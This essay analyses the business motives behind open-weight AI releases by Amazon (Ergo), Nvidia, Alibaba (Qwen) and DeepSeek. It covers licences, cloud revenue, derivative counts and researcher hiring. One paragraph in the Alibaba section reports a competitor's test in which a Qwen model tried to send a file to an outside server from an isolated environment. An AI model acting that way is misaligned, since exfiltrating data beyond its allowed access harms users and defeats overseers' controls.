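Ergo is close behind the best open models. On a test that Amazon built from its own engineers' work, Ergo completed 65% of tasks, compared with 59% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 85% for Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5. But Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored Ergo at 38 and Kimi at 47, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on the licence from a German AI site.

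Amazon says it released the model because customers asked for one. Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of Amazon's models and chips, said in a speech that customers were worried about security, regulation and continuity of supply, and wanted a strong open model from a supplier they could rely on (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Many of the leading open models are Chinese, and Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, told Fried that there was a gap for a capable open model from a trusted American company (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*).

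AWS already had many free models to rent computers for. Gillin (2026) reports in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, already had more than 100 of them. An earlier batch of 18, described in eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models*, included models from Mistral, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot and MiniMax. Amazon was therefore earning money from models that others had trained, without paying for the training, but it lacked a strong American model built around its own chips.

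Amazon needs people to use Ergo more than Nvidia needs them to use Nemotron. A customer who runs a different free model on AWS still pays Amazon, but might have used AWS even if Amazon hadn't released Ergo. Amazon puts the average cost of a task on its programming test at $1.41. If customers pay that price, Amazon would need to sell about 71 million such tasks to bring in $100 million, before subtracting its computing costs.

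Ergo's licence lets anyone run the model, modify it, build it into a product and pass it on, free of charge. But a company that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate contract with Amazon once its revenue reaches $20 million in twelve months. According to KIberblick, the limit applies to the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a large company needs a contract even if it sells only a little access to Ergo. Microsoft and Google are far above the limit, as are many smaller cloud providers.

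Amazon has kept control over the most convenient way to use Ergo. If it simply wanted models to be cheap everywhere, it would let its rivals compete to host Ergo and drive the price down. Customers can still run the model themselves, including on machines they rent from Google, but few will, because even the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight of its B200s.

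Amazon could have sold Ergo only through Bedrock, without publishing the weights. It most likely published them because customers are more willing to start using a model they are free to run elsewhere, even if they never do. This fits what DeSantis and Wood say customers want, and publishing the weights costs Amazon little as long as AWS remains the easiest place to run the model.

### The letter of July 2026

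On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Amazon and many other companies published an open letter defending open-weight models. NVIDIA's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 235 companies and other organisations, and Microsoft's later copy (2026) lists about 270. Huang says he was one of the letter's authors.

The signatories asked the American government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also asked policymakers to treat distillation as a normal technique and to address unlawful copying of closed models through narrower legal and commercial measures. They acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

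Most of the signatories sell something that people need more of, or can make more cheaply, when models are free.

| What they sell | Some of the signatories | What they gain from free models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Groq | More buyers for hardware |
| Cloud computing and servers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave, Dell, Lenovo | More computing to rent out or equip |
| Access to other developers' open models | Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten | Products they don't have to train |
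| Advertising, apps and business software | Meta, SAP, Workday, Zoom, Uber | Lower costs |
| Their own models | OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to release weights, but also free competitors |
| Investment in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Y Combinator | Cheaper inputs for the companies they fund |

Granting the request for computing power would directly help the first two groups, because the government money for start-ups' computing would go to companies that sell it.

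OpenAI's signature is surprising because the company makes its money mainly from closed models. It has also released some open ones, called gpt-oss, and signing committed nobody to releasing anything else. Anthropic, Apple and Oracle did not sign. Anthropic's absence fits its business of selling access to closed models. Oracle's is harder to explain, because Oracle rents out computers for AI and should gain from free models much as Amazon does. We can use the table to explain why companies might sign, but not to predict which ones will.

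The letter never mentions China, although the campaign around it was prompted by some officials' suggestions that Chinese models be restricted. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, credits a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association with helping to keep open models out of the administration's voluntary safety reviews. MacCarthy agrees with the campaigners that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but objects that the campaign "overshot its mark", because a model can be dangerous whether or not its developer publishes the weights, and the government could test both open and closed models.

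Nvidia's part in this campaign is better evidence of its motive than Nemotron is. Nvidia defended its competitors' right to stay on the market, even though restrictions on better Chinese models could have helped its own. That makes sense if it expects competitors' models to increase demand for its chips. It may also have wanted good relations with China, where it hopes to sell again. However, its forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre processors there, so for now it earns from Chinese models mainly when people elsewhere run them.

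### Keeping the customers

A free model can run on a rival's hardware. Sun had the same problem with Java, which also ran on its competitors' machines. If AMD's chips cost less than Nvidia's and ran every open model equally well, Nvidia would be paying to train models that helped AMD.

Nvidia's main protection against competitors is CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on its chips. Researchers have written AI programs for CUDA for well over a decade, so a new model usually runs on Nvidia's chips first and with the least trouble. Free weights bring in customers who probably lack the engineers to work around this existing advantage. The NVFP4 format also ties customers to Nvidia, but less strongly, because other companies can convert a model into formats that suit their own chips, though this takes work and may reduce the model's quality.

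In September 2026, Nvidia also agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the site where people get the models. At Nvidia's October margin, repaying that would take about $17 billion of extra chip sales, or 4% of a year's revenue. Hugging Face has its own income, so chip sales need not cover the whole price, but the purchase is a far larger investment in open models than training one. Huang promised that the site would keep supporting rival chips and clouds and would not require Nvidia's hardware.

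*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) said in October that the US Justice Department was asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. Officials were also looking into whether Nvidia had offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to Bao's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that cites Reuters. An inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing, but such deals, if confirmed, would show that Nvidia relies on more than the quality of its chips to keep its customers. Huang had stepped down as chief executive by November, but on 4 December Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*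 (2026).

Amazon ties Ergo to its cloud mostly through speed. The model produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips, and a faster version reaches 2,200 by adding a second chip announced at the same event. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's observation that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own hardware and that it was unclear how easily others could run it. Customers who leave AWS keep the weights but lose that speed. Those who follow the published instructions for running Ergo themselves will buy or rent Nvidia's chips.

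There is less direct evidence of what either company intended. Fried writes that Amazon "can give away the model and still make money running it", but that is the reporter's analysis, and Amazon's executives talked about what customers wanted. Huang likewise wrote about access and competition. Neither company has produced a business case like the one in Zuckerberg's 2024 essay. The case for a hardware motive rests on what the companies did, and it is stronger for Amazon, whose licence limits rival hosts. Nvidia's conduct is consistent with the same motive, but also with a sincere belief in open models, which a company selling chips to everyone can act on at very little cost.

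## Alibaba: making Qwen the model that others build on

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, also owns China's largest AI cloud business and has published the weights of its Qwen models since 2023. Like Amazon, it can earn money from a free model by renting out the computers that run it. But Qwen is best known as the model that other developers use as a starting point for their own. That suggests a further motive, because developers who build on Alibaba's model may be easier to keep as customers.

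### How a model becomes a standard

Suppose an insurer wants a model that reads claims. An engineer downloads a medium-sized Qwen model and spends a few weeks learning which instructions it follows reliably, how well it copes with long documents and where it makes things up. The engineer then fine-tunes it on several thousand old claims. The derivative has the same internal structure as Qwen and splits text into tokens the same way. Often it is an adapter, a small file of adjustments to Qwen's weights that is useless with any other model. The insurer then tests the derivative, gets its lawyers to approve it and connects it to its other software.

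If a better model from another family comes out, the insurer can reuse its old claims and tests, but it has to learn the new model, fine-tune it and get it approved. Switching therefore makes sense only if the improvement justifies that work.

Other people's work strengthens this effect. Programmers who write software for running models tend to support the most popular families first, and volunteers publish compressed copies that fit on a laptop. Someone choosing a model for the first time finds more guides and ready-made variants for the popular family, which gives them a reason to pick it too. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements and then to more adoption.

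Qwen is a standard only in an informal sense. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, gets companies to agree on a written specification, publishes it and changes it by a set procedure. Any manufacturer can then make a product that conforms, so buyers can usually switch suppliers. Qwen's only specification is the files that Alibaba publishes, and Alibaba can change the design in the next version without asking anyone. An informal standard based on a single company's product tends to favour that company.

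Another informal standard in AI came from OpenAI, one of Alibaba's competitors. Many other companies' services now accept OpenAI's format for sending requests to a model. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* (2025) gives developers sample code that uses OpenAI's software library, with Alibaba's web address, an access key and the model's name filled in. Customers who only send requests can move from Qwen to another compatible service by changing those three items, though they should still test the new model. Lock-in is a greater risk for people who have modified the weights.

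### Downloads and derivatives

Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University. Its lead then grew. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), an article from China's official trade-promotion council, cites an August 2026 Hugging Face report that counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen that year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

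Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads, but press accounts disagree about the period. CCPIT reports this as the total across all sites since Qwen began, and Fortune (2026) as the total for the past six months. CCPIT's version is easier to believe, because Fortune's would require roughly a billion downloads from other sites in half a year.

Download counts can misrepresent how many people use a model. A server that fetches the file every time it starts can add hundreds of downloads without adding a user, while a company that downloads a model once may use it to serve millions of people. *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that nobody has a full picture of how widely open models are used, because anyone can run them on suitable hardware. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, also cautions that downloads don't directly measure deployment or revenue.

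Derivatives are better evidence that people are building on Qwen, because somebody had to make and upload each one. Published counts range from 100,000 to 300,000, mainly because they use different definitions. People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from, and model pages also carry tags. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, from early 2026, counted more than 113,000 models with Qwen as their base and more than 200,000 with a Qwen tag. A tag may mean only that a model is related to Qwen in some way. But the lower figure could miss derivatives whose uploaders didn't name a base model.

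| Source | Count of Qwen derivatives | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| Luong, March 2026 | Over 100,000 | Models with Qwen as their stated base |
| Hugging Face, early 2026 | Over 113,000 | The same |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | 151,448 | The same, about seven months later |
| Kotasthane and colleagues, August 2026 | Over 200,000 | Models with a Qwen tag |
| Alibaba, August 2026 | Over 300,000 | Models with a Qwen tag, or models on several sites |

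The August count comes from a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm. According to the report, people uploaded roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. That would bring the earlier 113,000 to between 151,000 and 158,000, which agrees well with the August count. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. Qwen had 4.7 times as many as Llama, which implies about 32,000 for Llama.

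Most of these derivatives probably matter little. Many are compressed copies of a model or versions prepared for further fine-tuning, which save effort but add no new abilities. About half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026), and the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads.

Qwen's share of new derivatives is more revealing than the total, because it shows what developers are choosing now. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of the new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 used a Chinese base model. BestHub, a website for programmers, puts the share for Qwen alone at 69% by February 2026. Both figures seem to come from the ATOM Project, which tracks about 1,500 leading open models (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Derivatives of obscure models may not appear in its data, so Qwen's share of all new derivatives is probably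 lower.

### Singapore, Abu Dhabi and South Korea

Qwen has also attracted national AI projects, which often can't afford to train a large model from scratch. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. It based earlier versions on Llama and Google's Gemma, but in November 2025 it released one based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which it trained further on text in the region's languages. In Abu Dhabi, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used a Qwen2.5 model of the same size for K2 Think, a reasoning model it released in September 2025 and presented as a national achievement.

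South Korea's government was less willing to depend on Qwen. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's main search company, from a competition to develop a national model. Naver had trained the language part itself but had used Qwen's image-processing component, including its weights. The government decided this did not meet its requirement for independence.

These projects bring Alibaba prestige, but not necessarily revenue. AI Singapore, the university and the people who download their models can run them on anybody's computers.

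### Cloud revenue

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has made a business case much like the complements argument. Kotasthane and colleagues quote him as saying that Alibaba benefits from open source because "it will drive demand for AI", which creates a need for computing power, first for training and later for inference. At the World Government Summit in 2026, Tsai said that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open ones. He contrasted them with companies such as Alibaba and Google, which also own clouds and applications.

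Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, made a slightly different argument to investors. According to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*, he said that offering stronger models through Alibaba's cloud makes the company's other services more attractive. That is a reason to develop good models but not to give them away, since it would apply at least as well to a model available only from Alibaba.

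Alibaba's cloud business has grown. Its revenue rose 34% year on year in the September 2025 quarter (Alibaba Group, *Alibaba’s Investments in AI and Comprehensive Consumption Underpin Solid Q2 Results*, 2025), 36% in the following quarter (Alibaba Group, 2026) and 45% in the June 2026 quarter (Alibaba Group, *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results*, 2026). In the September 2026 quarter it rose 53%, to 60.97 billion yuan, or about $9.1 billion, according to an article on Tencent's news site (饶, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, 2026). The last two figures also include T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer, so they are not exactly comparable with the first two.

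Kotasthane and colleagues write that the 34% growth came "in significant part" from developers who built on free Qwen models and ran them on Alibaba's cloud. They give no breakdown to support this, and Alibaba's results don't contain one. The results do give a range for how much of the growth came from AI as a whole. In the September 2026 quarter, cloud revenue was about 21.1 billion yuan higher than a year earlier. Revenue from AI-related products was 17.9 billion yuan, and Alibaba said that it had at least doubled. The increase was therefore at least 9 billion yuan but less than 17.9 billion, or between 42% and 85% of the cloud's total growth.

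Qwen accounts for some unknown part of that. A customer that rents Alibaba's chips to train its own model or run DeepSeek's would probably also count towards AI revenue, as would one that pays for a closed Qwen model. According to *阿里最新财报：云外部收入增长64%，下一代超节点产品计划明年一季度推出* (陈, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, Alibaba said demand came from AI labs, which needed computing power for training and inference, and from companies in the internet, car, robotics, finance and biotechnology industries. Some of those companies may have come to Alibaba because they already knew Qwen, but the published figures don't show how many, so none of the growth can be traced specifically to the open models.

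Alibaba also gives its competitors a share of whatever demand Qwen creates. Its June filing cites a study by the research firm Omdia that put Alibaba's share of China's AI cloud market at 38.1% in 2025. If people who run Qwen in China chose cloud providers in the same proportions as everyone else, almost 62% of their spending would go to other companies. Alibaba's share is probably much smaller abroad, where Amazon and Microsoft are stronger. Amazon tried to avoid losing business to competitors in this way by requiring large companies that host Ergo to sign a contract. Alibaba published Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets any cloud company sell access to the model without paying.

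The models are expensive to develop. The division that contains Alibaba's AI labs, the Qwen app and an office assistant called QwenWork had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan in the September 2026 quarter and lost 10.5 billion. The cloud division's profit, on the same measure, was 8.8 billion, which would not have covered the loss even on the implausible assumption that all of it was due to Qwen. But this comparison overstates the cost of the open models, because Alibaba attributed part of the increase in losses to running the Qwen app, which it would have to pay for whether or not it published any weights.

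### The Max models

Alibaba publishes the weights of a wide range of small and medium-sized models, but it has never released everything. It has usually kept the weights of its largest models, which it calls Max, private and sold access to the models instead.

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Mid-2026 | Closed |
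| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, for text only |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |

*Primers • Alibaba Qwen 2.5* notes that people could use Qwen2.5-Max through Alibaba's chat service and API but could not download it. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes Qwen3.7-Max as closed "like other top-tier Qwen models since late 2025".

Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August 2026 and published the weights within a week. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, it was the first Max model people could download, although the open version could not process images. The article treats the release as a response to Kimi K3, a larger and stronger open model that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had announced a few weeks earlier.

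Alibaba returned to closed weights with Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Stan contrasts the model with "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8-Max was unusual among the Max models in having open weights. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports that Alibaba will gradually release the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models.

By November, Alibaba had reason to want more revenue. In the September quarter, it spent 50.5 billion yuan on equipment and other investments, 60% more than a year earlier, and 34.5 billion yuan more cash left the company than came in. In October, China also published a draft export catalogue that could limit which weights companies may send abroad. Either the need for revenue or the draft catalogue could help explain why Qwen4-Max is closed, but Alibaba may also have kept it closed out of habit.

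Alibaba seems to have consistently separated the models that spread the Qwen name from the models that customers pay for, with one exception under pressure from a competitor. This history fits poorly with the theory that it gave its models away until developers depended on them and then began to charge. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max eight months before Qwen overtook Llama, while its terms for the smaller models became more generous. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that it put restrictive licences on two Qwen2.5 models in 2024 but released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 in 2025.

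Alibaba's cloud growth also accelerated from 34% to 45% while its newest Max models were closed, so any help the free models gave the business evidently did not depend on releasing its best ones.

### How strong is the lock-in?

Llama once had most of the advantages that Qwen has now. People had made tens of thousands of derivatives of it, popular software such as llama.cpp carried its name, and Meta's licence required many derivatives to do the same. Qwen still overtook it in downloads 26 months after Llama 2 came out. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, described 2025 as "the end of Llama" and said that Qwen had replaced it as the default choice.

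This could happen without developers converting their old Llama projects, because they began most of their new ones with other models. The number of Llama derivatives even seems to have grown, from 27,000 in early 2026 to about 32,000 in August. The work of switching discourages developers from rebuilding a finished product, but it matters much less when they start a new one. In a field that grows this quickly, new projects soon outnumber old ones. Qwen gained about a quarter of its derivatives in the first seven months of 2026, and a competitor could gain just as quickly.

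The national projects did not commit to Qwen either. AI Singapore moved from Llama to Gemma and Qwen within about two years and kept offering versions based on Gemma. The university in Abu Dhabi based the second version of K2 Think, released in January 2026, on a model it had trained itself.

Alibaba also can't raise the price of Qwen the way a supplier normally does with captive customers, because the insurer in the earlier example already has its copy.

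The argument for lock-in is therefore mainly about what happens when the insurer replaces its model. Models become outdated quickly, because they contain no information about events after their training and within a year the insurer's competitors may be using something much better. The next Qwen has some advantages as a replacement, because the engineers know roughly how it will behave and their software probably supports it already.

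But an adapter made for Qwen3 won't normally fit Qwen4, because the numbers it adjusts have changed. The insurer would have to fine-tune and test the model again even if it stayed with Alibaba, which makes an upgrade a natural time to try a competitor. Only familiarity and tools, which are the smaller part of what makes switching hard, keep it with Qwen.

Hosting may tie customers to Alibaba more tightly. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. Even if compressed as much as Amazon compressed the smallest version of Ergo, it would take up about 1.4 terabytes, so most businesses would have to rent access to it. Other companies can compete to host Qwen3.8-Max because it is open, but Qwen4-Max is available only from Alibaba, so a business that relies on it is in the same position as a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic. The free models could lead developers to the paid one, since someone who has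 learned to use a small Qwen may find the large one easier to adopt.

Alibaba's prices don't suggest that it has much power over these customers yet. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, only slightly more than Meta's standard rate for Muse Spark 1.2 and 50% more than Amazon's for Ergo. A company that believed its customers could not leave would probably charge more, although it might keep prices low while it was still attracting customers.

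Depending on one model family also has risks for users. According to Stan, the Canadian developer Cohere reported in October 2026 that an open Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and one incident in a test does not show what the model does in ordinary use. But derivatives can inherit a base model's faults, so a report like this can worry people who use a derivative and have never used the original.

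A simpler explanation for Qwen's lead is that Alibaba keeps publishing models that are convenient to build on. Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 48.5 for Qwen4-Max, but few people can afford to fine-tune a model as large as the biggest Kimi models. Meinhardt and colleagues note that smaller Chinese labs concentrate on a single main model, while Alibaba has enough money and computing power to maintain many sizes and types. It has released more than 460 models, according to Fortune. Google, which also publishes small models, has the second-most derivatives, as we would expect if developers chose models more for their size than out of loyalty.

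If Alibaba stopped releasing small models, developers who are locked in would pay for closed ones or keep using old versions, while those who chose Qwen for convenience would move to whoever published the next good set. Most of Llama's users moved. Kotasthane and colleagues expect that China may begin to restrict releases once foreign developers depend on its models, but Alibaba can't count on that dependence lasting after the releases stop. For Qwen to remain the model that others build on, Alibaba has to keep paying for new small models, which makes the small Qwen4 models more important to its position than the closed flagship.

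## DeepSeek: open publication as a way to attract researchers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, had no advertising business like Meta's or cloud business like Alibaba's that could profit from free models. Its parent was High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that Liang also ran. DeepSeek sells access to its models through an API, but publishing the weights lets any cloud company compete for those customers. Liang publishes them anyway because, in his view, it earns the lab respect and gives its researchers a sense of accomplishment.

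The lab became famous in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 did about as well as o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model. OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1, but DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that described its training method.

DeepSeek's researchers started from an existing DeepSeek model, V3, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, explains that a program could assign the rewards by checking a mathematical answer or running code. The first version, R1-Zero, learned to check its own work without human examples of reasoning to copy. But its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the final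 R1 in several further stages. Other labs could use all of this, which made R1 a scientific success as well as a popular product.

### Liang's explanation

Liang rarely speaks to the press, and his fullest public account of the policy is a July 2024 interview with a Chinese business publication, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The interviewer asked what would protect DeepSeek if it gave its innovations away. Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's value lay in its team and in what the team learned by doing the work, which nobody could copy from a file. In his view, the company lost nothing by publishing, and researchers found it satisfying when others followed their ideas. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that it made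 a company attractive.

Liang was too quick to dismiss secrecy. Later in the same interview, he said that copying technology takes time and money, and that this gives Nvidia strong protection from competitors even though its chips contain no real secrets. A temporary lead can be worth a lot to a company that sells access to its models, as Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2026.

DeepSeek had less to gain from keeping its models closed because it was hardly trying to make money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that he set API prices slightly above cost and had not meant to start the price war that followed the release of DeepSeek's V2 model in May 2024. He also said that selling cloud services was not the main goal and that the company had no need to develop applications. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

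High-Flyer could afford this. ChinaTalk describes it as one of China's four largest quantitative funds, last valued at $8 billion, and as DeepSeek's only source of funding at the time. Fortune (2025) reports that the fund began building computing systems with Nvidia chips in 2019 and became one of the few Chinese companies with more than 10,000 high-end chips before the United States restricted their sale. "Money has never been the problem for us," Liang said in 2024, adding that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. A start-up funded by venture capital would have had to justify to its investors why it was giving away its only product, but Liang had no such investors.

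Another reason he gave was that he wanted other companies to build their products on DeepSeek's models, which is similar to Alibaba's hope for Qwen. When the interviewer asked how DeepSeek could remain the first choice for researchers, he said the best people want to work on the hardest problems, and he didn't mention openness. He also described how anyone on the team could use the company's chips without asking for approval, a freedom few employers could match.

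Liang linked open source to staff more directly in 2026. He spoke to investors on 20 May, when DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. A record of the meeting leaked in July. Liang said that open source and low prices "make employees feel a real sense of accomplishment" and hold the organisation together, according to the translation quoted in *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, a post on the personal blog kuber.studio.

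Liang's private statement to investors is better evidence than a press interview, but it comes from a leaked document, and investors want to hear that an expensive policy has a purpose. He was talking mainly about keeping people who already worked at DeepSeek, and he gave low prices as much credit as open source.

### What publication is worth to a researcher

When a lab keeps its work secret, outsiders can see that its model is good but not which researchers made it good. The employer knows, so it can pay its best people less than a fully informed competitor would. *Reveal or Conceal?* (Wu, 2023), a study of computer scientists with doctorates, starts from this problem. Publication reduces the employer's advantage, so a researcher who expects to leave with a public reputation may accept lower pay now, or choose the open lab when the pay is equal.

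The economists Lerner and Tirole made a similar argument in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002) to explain why skilled programmers gave their work away. Some wanted better jobs or access to venture capital later, and others wanted the admiration of their peers. Lerner and Tirole grouped both motives as a "signaling incentive". This incentive is stronger when the right people can see the work, when effort strongly affects the result and when the result reveals talent. Open-source code largely meets these conditions because a stranger can read what each person contributed and judge how difficult it was. Lerner and Tirole drew on four projects, including Linux and the Apache web server, and noted that companies such as IBM had hired Apache contributors. They did not test the theory statistically.

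Lerner and Tirole also identified a risk for employers. They expected open-source programmers to change jobs more easily, because much of what they know is useful elsewhere. An open lab attracts researchers by making their work visible, but competitors can also use that visibility to decide whom to hire.

It is hard to measure how much pay researchers would give up for the freedom to publish, because the best ones tend to get both. Simply comparing salaries can therefore hide the trade-off. In 2004, the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing different job offers made to the same person, using 164 offers to 66 biologists who were finishing their first research post after a doctorate. According to Williams's MIT lecture notes, *Scientific workforce* (2015), he found that pay was about 20% lower in jobs with a scientific orientation, such as those that allowed publication. The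 result was similar when Stern left out university jobs, but the discount disappeared when he ignored who had received which offer.

In Stern's model, open science can either raise or lower researchers' pay. Firms that take part may get more out of their researchers, who can then bargain for a share of the gain, but researchers may also accept lower pay in order to publish. Suppose openness makes a researcher worth $30,000 a year more to the firm and the researcher can obtain half of that, which raises pay by $15,000. If the same researcher would give up $40,000 to publish, pay falls by $25,000 overall. In Stern's notation, pay falls when α, the value of openness to the scientist, is greater than φβ, where β is the extra output and φ is the scientist's share of it. The 20% discount is the net result of both effects, so it may understate how much these biologists cared about publishing.

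It is still a small sample from another field, collected more than twenty years ago. Williams points out that Stern's data can't distinguish scientists who enjoy taking part in science from those building a record for their next job, a difference that matters to a lab hoping to save on salaries. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that people who valued publishing mainly because it helped them get jobs wanted less compensation for giving it up than people who wanted to advance knowledge. Some would have given it up for nothing. But more able and better-trained scientists generally wanted more, which suggests that openness could be most useful to a lab that hires only the best.

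Newer evidence covers AI researchers, though it concerns papers rather than weights. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes its referees' reports even on papers it rejects, so they could compare accepted authors with rejected ones whose papers had received similar ratings. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was largest for students and people in temporary research posts. Publishing therefore seems to help AI researchers prove themselves.

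Their later publication records give the theory less support. Five years after moving, researchers at those large companies were publishing about 57% fewer papers than those who took tenure-track university posts. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute summarises a separate study of 42,000 AI researchers, in which people who left universities for industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year and earned 63% more than similar people who moved between universities.

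Stern's discount means that a job paying 80 with freedom to publish is about as attractive as one paying 100 without it, so an employer that restricts publishing has to pay 25% more. The AI researchers who went into industry got well over twice that premium. They also got more computing power and gave up things like teaching and job security, so their choices don't show how much they valued publishing alone. But many AI researchers have evidently been willing to publish less for enough money.

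### Who joined and who left

DeepSeek recruited much as this theory would suggest, hiring people who had little reputation and a lot to gain from building one. Liang told the interviewer in 2024 that the team consisted mostly of new graduates from top universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies and people a few years into their careers. Everyone who worked on V2 came from within China.

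Chi Yu, who joined DeepSeek as a research intern in July 2023, told the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊 why the company was attractive (*再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价*, 2026). Chi was in the first year of a doctorate, wanted to work on AGI and liked the idea of building a large model from scratch. DeepSeek had few staff, and each had a lot of computing power. Liang assigned Chi to set up the company's early software for reinforcement learning, the technique behind R1. DeepSeek was registered the month Chi arrived and had not yet released a model, so Chi cannot have been attracted by a record of open releases.

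Chi told the magazine that DeepSeek paid more than many of its competitors. This doesn't refute the theory, because Stern's comparison shows that good researchers' high pay can easily hide a discount. Someone able to pass DeepSeek's three rounds of interviews might have earned even more elsewhere. Still, there is no sign that DeepSeek used openness to save on salaries.

The company has other attractions that a closed lab could copy. Many technology workers in China are expected to work twelve hours a day, six days a week, but DeepSeek has neither overtime nor performance targets, according to Royle (2026) in *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't*. *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026), an article from a Chinese investment news service, reports that Liang believes people can do only six to eight hours of good work a day and that tired researchers waste expensive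 computing time.

Publication made some of DeepSeek's researchers attractive to other employers. 冯 lists four prominent researchers who left between November 2025 and April 2026, most of whom moved into senior jobs. The table adds well-known departures from the Qwen and Llama teams.

| Researcher | Worked on | Next job |
|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | DeepSeek | Head of Xiaomi's AI model lab |
| Wang Bingxuan | DeepSeek | Tencent's model team |
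| Ruan Chong | DeepSeek | Chief scientist of a self-driving company |
| Guo Daya | DeepSeek | One of the heads of agent development at ByteDance's AI lab |
| Lin Junyang | Qwen | Founder of an AI start-up in Shanghai |
| Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix | Llama | Co-founders of Mistral |

Guo was the first-named author of the R1 paper. A competitor that wanted to know who understood R1 could have started there.

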